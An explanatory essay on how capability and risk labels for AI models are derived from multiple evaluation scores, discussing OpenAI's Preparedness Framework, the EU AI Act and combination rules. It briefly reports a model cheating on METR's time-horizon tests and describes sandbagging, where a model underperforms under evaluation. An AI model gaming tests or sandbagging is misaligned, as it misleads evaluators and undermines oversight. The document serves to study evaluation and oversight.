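# Defining capability and risk labels for AI systems from several evaluation indicators

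## Indicators, scores and labels in AI evaluation

Capability and risk labels are categories that developers and regulators assign to AI models, usually with duties attached. Examples include OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" and European law's "systemic risk". The labels are nearly always based on several test results, which seldom all support the same label. Choosing a label from these results is a measurement problem, and psychologists, psychiatrists and examination boards debated their own versions of it long before there were AI models to test.

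Suppose a developer has finished training a model and must decide whether it counts as High in cybersecurity, which would require safeguards before release. Testers have run six evaluations, each scored from 0 to 100, and the developer decided in advance what score on each would be cause for concern. The numbers are invented.

| Evaluation | Score | Value fixed in advance | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
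| Security puzzles | 92 | 80 | yes |
| Writing attacks on known software flaws | 84 | 70 | yes |
| Finding flaws in source code | 71 | 60 | yes |
| Working for hours without human help | 63 | 60 | yes |
| Breaking into a simulated company network | 30 | 50 | no |
| Expert-led attack on well-defended software | 20 | 40 | no |

Each row gives an indicator, which is one observed result that bears on the label. An indicator can be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way) or the outcome of red-teaming, in which experts try to draw the dangerous behaviour out of the model. The six results together make up the model's evaluation profile. Their average, 60, is a combined score, which is one number calculated from the whole profile. If the developer has decided that an average of 55 or more means High, then 55 is the threshold and High is the label. The values in the third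 column are also thresholds, each for a single indicator.

So the same model is High by its average, or if the developer requires any four of the six. It is not High if the developer requires all six or trusts only the bottom two rows, which look most like a real attack.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, combines automated tests with slower "deep dives". The automated tests have "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a given capability. The deep dives, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, then check what the automated tests suggest. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, applies "holistic judgment" to all the available evidence instead of using a formula, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations.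 Like the average in the invented case, the committee turns a profile into a label, but it can also take account of factors that an average can't reflect, such as a badly built test. However, an outsider with the same six numbers can't work out what the label should have been.

### The labels in use

OpenAI's High label covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Critical label covers capabilities that open a new kind of route to such harm, and it imposes duties during development as well as before release. These definitions come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

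Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the label CB-1 for significant help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class defined in Article 51 and Annex XIII. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic risk categories" for kinds of harm, such as large-scale cyberattacks, rather than for a class of models.

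OpenAI assigns labels separately for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), so one model can carry several. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the ratings for two models that OpenAI launched together in November 2026. Both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra is High in self-improvement; GPT-6.2 Sol falls below that level. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the testing document released with the models, has a separate group of evaluations for each area, with a heading next to each group for "additional informational assessments". So only some of the many tests that developers run on a model are indicators for a given label.

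### Why duties need a yes or no

The evidence in the invented profile is graded, and a model that scores 54 differs very little from one that scores 56. Duties can't be adjusted that finely, because safeguards are either in place on the day of release or not, and an engineer who asks whether training may continue needs a yes or no rather than a score of 60. Developers can make duties more gradual by adding steps. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, with its most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group of testers at first. But a developer still either takes each step or doesn't, so each one needs its own threshold.

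OpenAI gives much the same reason for its own categories. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they played no part in running the process. It seems right to judge a label by whether it changes what people do. If no one would act differently on learning that a model is "medium", the profile alone would serve readers better.

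An evaluator can also be unsure of a number by a factor of more than twenty and still be fairly sure which side of a distant threshold it falls on. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, over 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if they are excluded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not endorse any of these numbers, but it still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion is very unlikely to have rested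 on the time horizon, so readers who want to rely on it need to know what other evidence supported it.

When a model is close to the threshold for a risk label, it is harder to decide whether the label applies, but the developer still has to act. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release, but did not assign the Critical label until September 1. During those weeks, its duties followed from doubt about the label. A rule can be deliberately cautious in this way by treating a model as belonging to the dangerous category until someone rules that out.

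### Performance, capability and risk

A person who labels a model "High" may be making any of three claims, some of which need much more support than others.

The most modest claim is about performance, for example, that the model averaged 60 on these six tests. An accurate record of the scores and test conditions is enough to support it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The model scored 99.9% with a harness unavailable to rival developers and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. Both scores are correct reports of performance, but neither means much unless the harness is named.

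A claim about capability also covers tasks the model wasn't tested on. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what it means to be capable at the task, and that most evaluators leave their theory unstated. Even a plain average assumes a theory, since it treats every question as equally informative. Under a different theory, in which some questions reveal more than others, two models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability estimates. Jo and Wilson also object to treating a model's errors as random slips. The phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding conversation all affect performance systematically, and adding more questions in the same format won't average out these effects.

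Performance can overstate capability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then built a second test from 20 more recently published flaws because it was concerned about contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Performance can also understate capability, so OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. Someone with better tools may get more out of the model later. The company also tracks "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse under evaluation than it would in real use.

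A success on a clean test shows that the model can do at least that much, but a failure may only show that the testers hadn't found the right way to ask. The 20 and the 30 in the bottom rows of the invented profile are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Labels also describe more than the tests contain. OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry requires that the model give people with only basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. High in self-improvement requires an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Both definitions compare what people could do with the model to what they could do without it. No benchmark has an item like that, so someone has to argue from the test items to the label.

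Risk also depends on conditions outside the model: who can use it, what they want, which safeguards are in place and how bad the harm would be. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is strong evidence of capability, but the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and it warns that the results do not describe the models with safeguards running, as in public use.

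Capability and risk can move in opposite directions. OpenAI found Astra much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. But in the company's tests of attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The label Critical describes Astra's capability, so it doesn't establish whether Astra is the riskier model. OpenAI therefore keeps a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a separate Safeguards Report on the safeguards meant to prevent harm. Its committee also considers how much danger other companies' models already pose.

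The wording of the labels blurs the difference between capability and risk. "Critical" sounds like a degree of danger, and "systemic risk" includes the word "risk". OpenAI sets its capability thresholds by working out how a capability could lead to severe harm and drawing the line where the danger would rise. That is a reason to care about the capability, but treating the label as an estimate of the danger from the released product means assuming a good deal that the tests didn't cover.

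### Constructs, latent variables and validity

To get from performance to capability, evaluators can borrow the psychologists' idea of a construct, which is a concept, such as intelligence or spatial reasoning, that no one observes directly and that is supposed to explain a wide range of behaviour. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI evaluators should measure constructs instead of performance on particular tasks. If navigating a new place, recognising a rotated shape and drawing an engineering blueprint all depend on spatial reasoning, then a good measure of spatial reasoning should predict success at similar tasks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A developer who speaks of a model's "cyber capability" is treating it as a construct that explains all six scores.

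A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from the pattern of the scores. It is the model's counterpart of a construct. The pattern may or may not support such a variable. An average can always be calculated, even of a person's height and salary, so the average of 60 in the example is not evidence that the six tests have anything in common. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) cautions more generally that evaluators see capability and risk only through indirect indicators, and that what they count as capability depends on the measuring procedure they chose.

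Validity is the extent to which a test measures what its designers meant it to measure. Reliability, which is easily confused with validity, means that repeated measurements give stable results. A model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark will score 100% every time, so its score is reliable but not a valid measure of skill. Evaluators also can't assume that a measure that is valid for people is valid for models. Wang and colleagues give the example of processing speed, which psychologists take as a sign of intelligence in humans. Smaller language models usually answer faster than larger ones, but nobody takes this as a sign that they are more intelligent.

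The developer with the six scores has to settle three things. The first is how to combine the scores, since the model is labelled High if they are averaged but not if all six must reach the threshold. The second is what justifies treating the result as a single attribute called cyber capability, when the puzzles and the simulated network may have little to do with each other. The third is where to set the threshold. The model's average is 60, so it would be released without the extra safeguards if the threshold were 65 instead of 55.

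## Rules that turn several indicators into one category

A combination rule is a fixed procedure for turning an evaluation profile into a label. Developers and regulators build most of their rules from a few simple ones, which are easiest to state for pass/fail indicators.

### The basic rules

An "at least k of n" rule gives a model the label if it passes at least k of the n indicators, no matter which ones. The extreme cases are the "all" rule (k = n), which requires the model to pass every indicator, and the "any" rule (k = 1), which requires it to pass only one.

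A developer who cares which tests a model passes can write alternative sets of requirements, each covering several indicators. A model gets the label if it passes everything in at least one set. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, recommends this approach. It starts from a threat model, a description of an attack that someone might carry out. Attackers can usually reach the same end with different combinations of capabilities, so each combination becomes its own set of minimum requirements. In Irregular's example, the threat is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks with no human help. An agent that can only write deceptive messages to chosen targets isn't a concern, but the risk is very different if it also has a basic ability to exploit flaws and move between computers.

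Irregular also has a way to decide whether a model meets a requirement. Testers plot the model's success rate against task difficulty and find the difficulty at which success falls to a preset rate, such as 10%.

To apply this to the six invented scores, suppose the developer can think of two routes to a serious attack. The first requires finding flaws in source code and attacking well-defended software. The second requires writing attacks on known flaws, working for hours without help and breaking into a company network. The invented model passes four of the six tests but fails one on each route, so it isn't High. A model that passed only the three tests on the second route would be High, though it wouldn't be under a four-of-six rule.

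The rule "at least four of six" is also a list of fifteen requirement sets, one for each way of choosing four tests, and it counts security puzzles as much as a network break-in. A developer who adopts it assumes that all fifteen combinations are about equally worrying. A developer who lists routes instead assumes that nobody will find one missing from the list. Listing routes seems the better choice where people understand the threat well, but a poor one where they don't.

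Averages use the scores themselves instead of passes and fails. They are compensatory rules, so a 92 on the puzzles can make up for a 20 against well-defended software. How much it makes up depends on the kind of average. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the n scores divided by n. The geometric mean is the nth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A single low score pulls the geometric mean down further than the arithmetic mean, and the harmonic mean further still. A developer can also combine an average with minimum scores, so that a high score on one indicator can't make up for a score below the minimum on another.

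| Rule | Result for the invented model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All six passed | 4 passed | not High |
| Any passed | 4 passed | High |
| At least 4 of 6 passed | 4 passed | High |
| Either of the two routes complete | neither complete | not High |
| Arithmetic mean of 55 or more | 60.0 | High |
| Geometric mean of 55 or more | 52.4 | not High |
| Harmonic mean of 55 or more | 44.1 | not High |
| Arithmetic mean of 55 or more, no score below 25 | mean 60.0, lowest score 20 | not High |

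### Categories without a required feature

An "all" rule produces a monothetic category, whose members all share the same features. An "at least k of n" rule with k below n produces a polythetic category, in which no single feature is necessary. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known account of such categories in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He found no feature common to all board games, card games and ball games, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family.

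Wittgenstein didn't offer a definition, but Morton Beckner, a philosopher of biology, came closer to one in 1959. In his version, each member of the category has a large but unspecified number of the listed features, many members share each feature, and no feature belongs to every member. The biologists Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath took up the idea in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963) under the name "polythetic". In 1975 the anthropologist Rodney Needham pointed out that philosophers and biologists had reached the same idea separately. He also warned that comparing societies becomes much harder if anthropologists' categories are polythetic, because what holds for one member may not hold for another.

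The third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association published in 1980, specified how many features were required, which Beckner had left open. Its criteria for a major depressive episode included at least four of eight listed symptoms, such as poor sleep, loss of energy and difficulty concentrating. With a fixed number, two clinicians who agree on the symptoms must also agree on whether the patient meets that criterion, whereas with an unspecified number they could still disagree about the category. An outsider can also check whether the patient has the required number of symptoms, but can't check an "overall assessment" of the same list in this way.

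Members of a category defined by a fixed k can still differ greatly. Eight symptoms, each present or absent, can form 256 patterns, and 163 of them meet a rule that requires at least four symptoms. Two patients who meet this rule may have no symptom in common, because one can have the first four and the other the last four. In general, when a rule requires at least k of n features, two members must share at least 2k − n of them, which is zero for four of eight and two for five of eight. Under the four-of-six rule for cybersecurity, 22 of the 64 possible patterns qualify, and two High models might share only the ability to find flaws and the ability to work for hours without help.

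Critics of the DSM object that two people with the same diagnosis can have quite different symptoms, so a treatment that works for one may do nothing for the other. Similarly, a safeguard that a developer chooses because of a label may work for one AI system but not for another with the same label.

Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, replied that critics should look at how common each combination of symptoms is, as well as how many combinations there are. They combined a theoretical argument and a simulation with data on 155,474 people from four existing datasets, one each on post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, schizophrenia and anxiety. Symptoms tend to occur together, so a few combinations were common and most were very rare. The most common 1% of combinations covered between 33.1% and 78.6% of the people in each dataset.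 Depending on the dataset, between 41.7% and 99.8% of the combinations each occurred in less than 1% of the people.

This answers only part of the objection. It means the figure of 163 is a poor guide to how much patients vary. But in the dataset with the lowest coverage, about two thirds of people had a pattern outside the most common 1%, and Spiller and colleagues warn that findings from typical patients may not apply to this large group.

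AI skills probably occur together in a similar way, since a model that can find flaws in code can often exploit them too. A developer could check this by listing the combinations of skills that actual models have. However, there are far fewer frontier models than psychiatric patients, and a model with an unusual combination may be the most concerning.

### How rules multiply error

A test's false-alarm rate is the chance that a model passes without having the tested skill, and its sensitivity is the chance that a model with the skill passes. Suppose that each of six tests has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 90%, that a model has either all six skills or none, and that errors are independent, so an error on one test doesn't change the chance of an error on another.

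Suppose six independent tests each clear a harmless model 95% of the time and flag a dangerous one 90% of the time. An "any" rule applies the label if at least one test flags the model, so the chance of labeling a harmless model is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. An "all" rule applies the label only if every test flags the model, so the chance of labeling a dangerous model is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and the rule misses nearly half of dangerous models.

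| Rule on six tests | Independent errors: false alarms | Independent errors: sensitivity | Correlated errors: false alarms | Correlated errors: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 26.5% | over 99.9% | 15.7% | 95.0% |
| At least 2 | 3.3% | over 99.9% | 4.1% | 95.0% |
| At least 3 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 2.6% | 94.9% |
| At least 4 | under 0.1% | 98.4% | 2.5% | 94.2% |
| At least 5 | under 0.1% | 88.6% | 2.5% | 89.3% |
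| All | under 0.1% | 53.1% | 2.5% | 71.6% |

If the indicators' errors are independent, an intermediate threshold works far better than requiring just one positive indicator or requiring all of them. A rule of "at least three" falsely flags about one harmless model in 450 and misses about one dangerous model in 800.

The right-hand columns are for tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The calculation assumes that the six tests act as a single test half the time and err independently otherwise. Each test is still wrong as often as before. The "any" rule now raises fewer false alarms, and the "all" rule misses fewer dangerous models, but the rules in the middle lose most of their advantage. "At least three" now raises a false alarm for one harmless model in 38 and misses one dangerous model in 20. If the correlation were perfect, every rule would have the same 5% false-alarm rate and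 90% sensitivity as a single test, and the other five tests would add no information.

Errors in AI evaluation often share a cause. A badly built harness can lower every score that depends on it, and so can a model that sandbags. A model's failure on a capability test is weak evidence that it is safe, so developers have reason to avoid "all" rules, which require every test to be positive, for dangerous capabilities. But lowering k, the number of positive tests required, won't help much if the same weak prompting affects all six tests. A correlation of 0.5 between errors raises the "any" rule's miss rate to one dangerous model in 20, from one in a million when errors are independent.

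Error rates also depend on the number of tests. With twenty independent tests of the same quality, an "any" rule would have a false-alarm rate of 64%, and an "all" rule would have a sensitivity of 12%. Adding tests therefore changes how easily models get the label, even if every threshold stays the same. Under an "all" rule, a company that wanted to avoid the label could keep adding tests.

Test errors also affect requirement sets. If the errors are independent, the two invented attack routes give a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% and a sensitivity of about 95% for a model with all six skills. Sensitivity drops to about 73% for a model that has only the three skills on the longer route, because it must pass all three tests to be flagged. Irregular advises running each evaluation several times, which reduces chance errors but doesn't correct a fault that recurs in every run.

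An "any" rule can be hard to recognise when a proposal has more than two categories. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) sort AI systems into three tiers of access, from open use for learning up to closely supervised use of frontier systems. They rate each system on four axes: capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field where people use it, and a mixture of declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The system's tier is the highest that any axis indicates, or T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}. One axis is therefore enough to put a system in Tier 3, and the proposal uses an "any" rule at each boundary between tiers. If each axis independently gave a wrong Tier 3 rating to 5% of lower-tier systems, about 19% of those systems would end up in Tier 3.

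The rule is cautious and stops developers from lowering a system's tier by declaring a modest purpose. But it doesn't fit one of the arguments for it, Toh and Jain's claim that autonomy multiplies the consequences of misuse. If so, a system just below Tier 3 on all four axes could be more dangerous than one barely in Tier 3 on one axis and low on the rest, yet only the second gets the stricter controls.

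### Which choices move models across the line

Under the EU AI Act, a model can be labelled as having "systemic risk" only if it is a general-purpose AI model, which the Act describes as one with "significant generality" that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, several indicators can be combined into one result. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried several rules for doing this on real models.

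Burden and colleagues start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and keep four domains that seem most relevant: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Two domains have two parts, so each model gets six scores. Each score is the difficulty level, on a set of scales called ADeLe, at which the model succeeds half the time. They reject a plain average of benchmark results because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right.

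One study scored fifteen models, from early GPT models to OpenAI's o1, and varied the kind of mean, the threshold, and the number of abilities on which a model must reach the threshold.

The kind of mean made no difference at any of the seventeen thresholds the study applied, from 1.00 to 5.00 in steps of 0.25. In its published averages, each model's arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all fall on the same side of every threshold, and they differ by at most 0.14. The choice would matter only at a threshold that falls between a model's means. For example, a threshold of 4.10 would split the means of 4.13, 4.11 and 4.09 for one of the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output). Burden and colleagues suggest the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest.

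The threshold made a large difference.

| Threshold for the arithmetic mean | Models that qualify, of 15 | Models that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 8 | (the same eight qualify at 3.00) |
| 3.75 | 5 | LLaMA-3.2-90B, LLaMA-3.1-405B, DeepSeek distilled 7B |
| 4.00 | 4 | GPT-4o |
| 4.25 | 3 | DeepSeek distilled 14B |
| 4.50 | 1 | DeepSeek distilled 32B, OpenAI o1-mini |

The study favours a threshold of about 4.0, partly because that seems to include the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's arithmetic mean is 3.90, so it doesn't qualify at 4.0, while the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model does. The threshold would have to be lowered to 3.75 to match that intuition, or 4.0 would need another justification.

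The study also reports that requiring one more or one fewer ability can change the status of several models, especially when their scores are close together. If a model must reach the threshold on every ability, the number that qualify falls quickly as the threshold rises. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three domains out of four as one possible rule, since even the best models are occasionally weak in one area.

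The required count matters and the kind of mean doesn't because each model's scores are close together. For example, a model with scores of 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 has three means of 4.04 or 4.05, so it qualifies at 4.0 under any of them. It reaches 4.0 on four abilities, so it qualifies if the rule requires four and fails if it requires five. When a model's scores cluster around the threshold, small differences between them decide the count but barely affect any average.

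The agreement between the means for these fifteen language models may therefore not hold elsewhere. The invented cybersecurity profile has scores from 20 to 92, and its means range from 44 to 60. A developer with an uneven profile can't cite this study as evidence that the choice of mean is harmless.

A counting rule must also specify what it counts. The study tested counting rules on all six scores, but its suggested rule uses four domains. A model that reaches the threshold on both parts of the comprehension and expression domain and both parts of the reasoning domain passes four of the six abilities but only two of the four domains. Counting abilities instead of domains therefore gives these two domains twice the weight of the other two.

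### Article 51 and Annex XIII

Burden and colleagues leave the choice of a threshold to the authorities, and their study doesn't represent the Commission's position. The rule for the second step is set by law. *Article 51*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, uses an "any" rule, under which a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities according to appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The second is that the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. The law presumes that a model meets the first condition if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

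Neither condition has an exact combination rule inside it. The one about capabilities doesn't fix how many benchmarks a model must pass. For the other, *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account":

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
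- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users.

The list resembles the DSM's but can't be applied in the same way, because it sets no weights and no required number of criteria. Only the criterion for business users gives a value at which a model would pass, so the criteria a model meets can't be counted. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, which is closer to Beckner's unspecified number than to a requirement of four symptoms out of eight.

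Requiring a model to meet a fixed number of these criteria would work badly because some of them overlap. Researchers often estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the pieces of text or other data) in training, so the first three criteria largely measure size. The last two both measure reach. Under a rule of "at least four of seven", a very large model could meet most of the required criteria before anyone had tested what it could do. An official who weighs the criteria as a whole can allow for this overlap. However, as with OpenAI's committee, outsiders cannot predict or check the decision, although a provider can give reasons and ask the Commission to reassess it.

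Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when technical progress makes this necessary. The text in force on July 27, 2026 still has the original two conditions and the 10²⁵ presumption, and Annex XIII is unchanged since its adoption. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February made a review of the computation threshold a priority for the year and gave the systemic-risk criteria lower priority. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on July 27, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that it didn't suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital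 Omnibus* (2026).

The two-step structure creates a problem for ESM3, a family of AI models for designing proteins. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3's providers should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they call this judgement subjective. Other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world danger.

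ESM3's training used less than 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption doesn't apply. Because Article 51 is an "any" rule, the Commission could in principle designate the model anyway, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. But the full rule has the form "general-purpose, and either highly capable or designated", so the Commission can only designate a model that is already general-purpose. The Commission's non-binding guidelines suggest two signs of that: more than 10²³ operations in training, and the ability to generate language. ESM3 works with protein sequences, structures and functions, and takes no human language as input. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

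Qureshi and colleagues propose dropping the language requirement from the guidelines, but that may not be enough to cover the version of ESM3 that worries them most, the one with 1.4 billion parameters that anyone can download. They report that its training took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations on 771 billion tokens. The usual estimate for a model of that size and that much data is about 6.5 × 10²¹, which is below the guidelines' threshold of 10²³. The reported number fits ESM3's largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If it does belong to that version, the downloadable model meets neither the language requirement nor the computation threshold, and dropping the language requirement would not be enough to cover it. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose.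 That would cover the small version too, but it would take new legislation.

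## What a category keeps of the scores beneath it

A rule such as "at least four of six" applies thresholds at two stages. It first converts each indicator's score to a yes or a no, depending on whether the score reaches a threshold. It then checks whether at least four of the six are yeses.

Converting each score to a pass or fail discards how far it lies from its threshold. The invented cybersecurity model beat the threshold for security puzzles by 12 points and the threshold for working without help by 3, but each counts as one pass. Its score of 30 for breaking into a company network counts as a fail, as would a 0 or a 49. Converting the passes to a label then discards which tests the model passed and how many it passed beyond the required four. Six scores from 0 to 100 become one of 64 patterns of passes and fails, then one of seven possible counts of passes, then one of two labels.

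This can put models in a strange order. Suppose one model only just reaches the first four thresholds, with scores of 80, 70, 60 and 60, and gets 0 on the last two tests. It is rated High, though it averages only 45. A second model scores 100, 100, 100, 59, 49 and 39, which is far better on five of the six tests and one point worse on the other. It averages 74.5 but isn't rated High, because it passes only three tests.

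A rule that adds the scores first applies a threshold only once, to the total. It also loses information, because the total doesn't show which tests it came from. A second study for the Joint Research Centre contains enough data to compare the two kinds of rule on real models.

### One score for high-impact capabilities

One of the EU AI Act's two conditions for systemic risk is that a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest identifying models with these capabilities by a single score calculated from several benchmarks. Their proposal doesn't represent the European Commission's position.

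The worked example covers 33 models, the newest from early 2025, and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. The full proposal also includes two benchmarks that test models as agents using tools over many steps, which the example omits.

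The score comes from a three-step principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several variables that varies most from case to case.

1. For each benchmark i, calculate the mean score m_i across the models and a scale factor s_i, which measures how widely the scores spread. Subtract the mean from every score and divide by the scale factor. The benchmarks now have the same mean and spread, so none dominates merely because its scores range more widely.
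2. Find the weights c_i, with squares that add up to 1, that give the weighted sum of these standardised scores the largest possible variance across the models. This sum is the first principal component, or PC1.
3. For any new model with scores x_i, calculate PC1 = Σ c_i (x_i − m_i) / s_i.

The means, scale factors and weights stay fixed after the first two steps, so the third reduces to one multiplication per benchmark and a constant. With the scores written as fractions, the result is:

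PC1 = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25

Here x₁ to x₄ are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, in that order.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four benchmarks. The formula gives it 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98. The published table lists 0.993, and the difference comes from rounding in the formula. Hobbhahn and colleagues arbitrarily choose GPT-4o to mark the border, only for illustration, so their threshold is 0.99.

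When rescaled to add up to 1, the four weights are 0.264 for MMLU-Pro, 0.251 each for GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and 0.233 for HumanEval. These weights are nearly equal, but they apply to standardised scores. In the original scores, an extra percentage point on GPQA-diamond raises PC1 about 1.65 times as much as one on HumanEval, because the models' scores vary less on GPQA-diamond and each point is therefore a larger difference once standardised.

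PC1 accounts for 69% of the variance in the standardised scores, and the next two components account for 18% and 6%. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, each component would account for about 25%. Because PC1 weights the benchmarks nearly equally, its 69% share implies an average correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of benchmarks, so models that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

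The combined score, PC1, leaves out the other 31% of the variance, which reflects how the models' relative strengths differ across benchmarks. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku have almost the same PC1, at −0.510 and −0.527, but Gemini scored higher on GPQA-diamond (50.0% to 29.8%) and Claude scored higher on MATH-level-5 (44.2% to 27.1%).

Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret PC1 as "general capabilities", though they acknowledge that no one has fully demonstrated how to interpret it. The method, like an average, gives a result for any table of numbers, so the name needs other evidence to support it. The ranking changed little when they removed one benchmark at a time. Kendall's tau, which measures the agreement between the old and new rankings, stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, meaning that between 18 and 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. This supports the ranking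 as a whole, but most of those pairs are far apart, since the table runs from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's o3-mini. It is much weaker evidence about the models close to the threshold, which are the ones a regulator would have to argue about.

The proposal also includes a simpler version, in which the regulator scales every benchmark from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, with weights of about 0.25 each in this example. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect this version to lose very little. Their table supports this, since the nine models with a plain average of at least 0.638, GPT-4o's value, are the same nine with a PC1 at least as high as GPT-4o's.

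Running every benchmark on every model would be expensive, so the proposal sets minimum scores that a model must reach before the full calculation. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. One that passes must then score at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 before anyone runs the rest. The percentages are illustrative. In the table, 19 of the 33 models would stop after the first test, and 11 would clear all three minimums. Those 11 include all nine models that reach the PC1 threshold, so the minimums save work here without changing any label.

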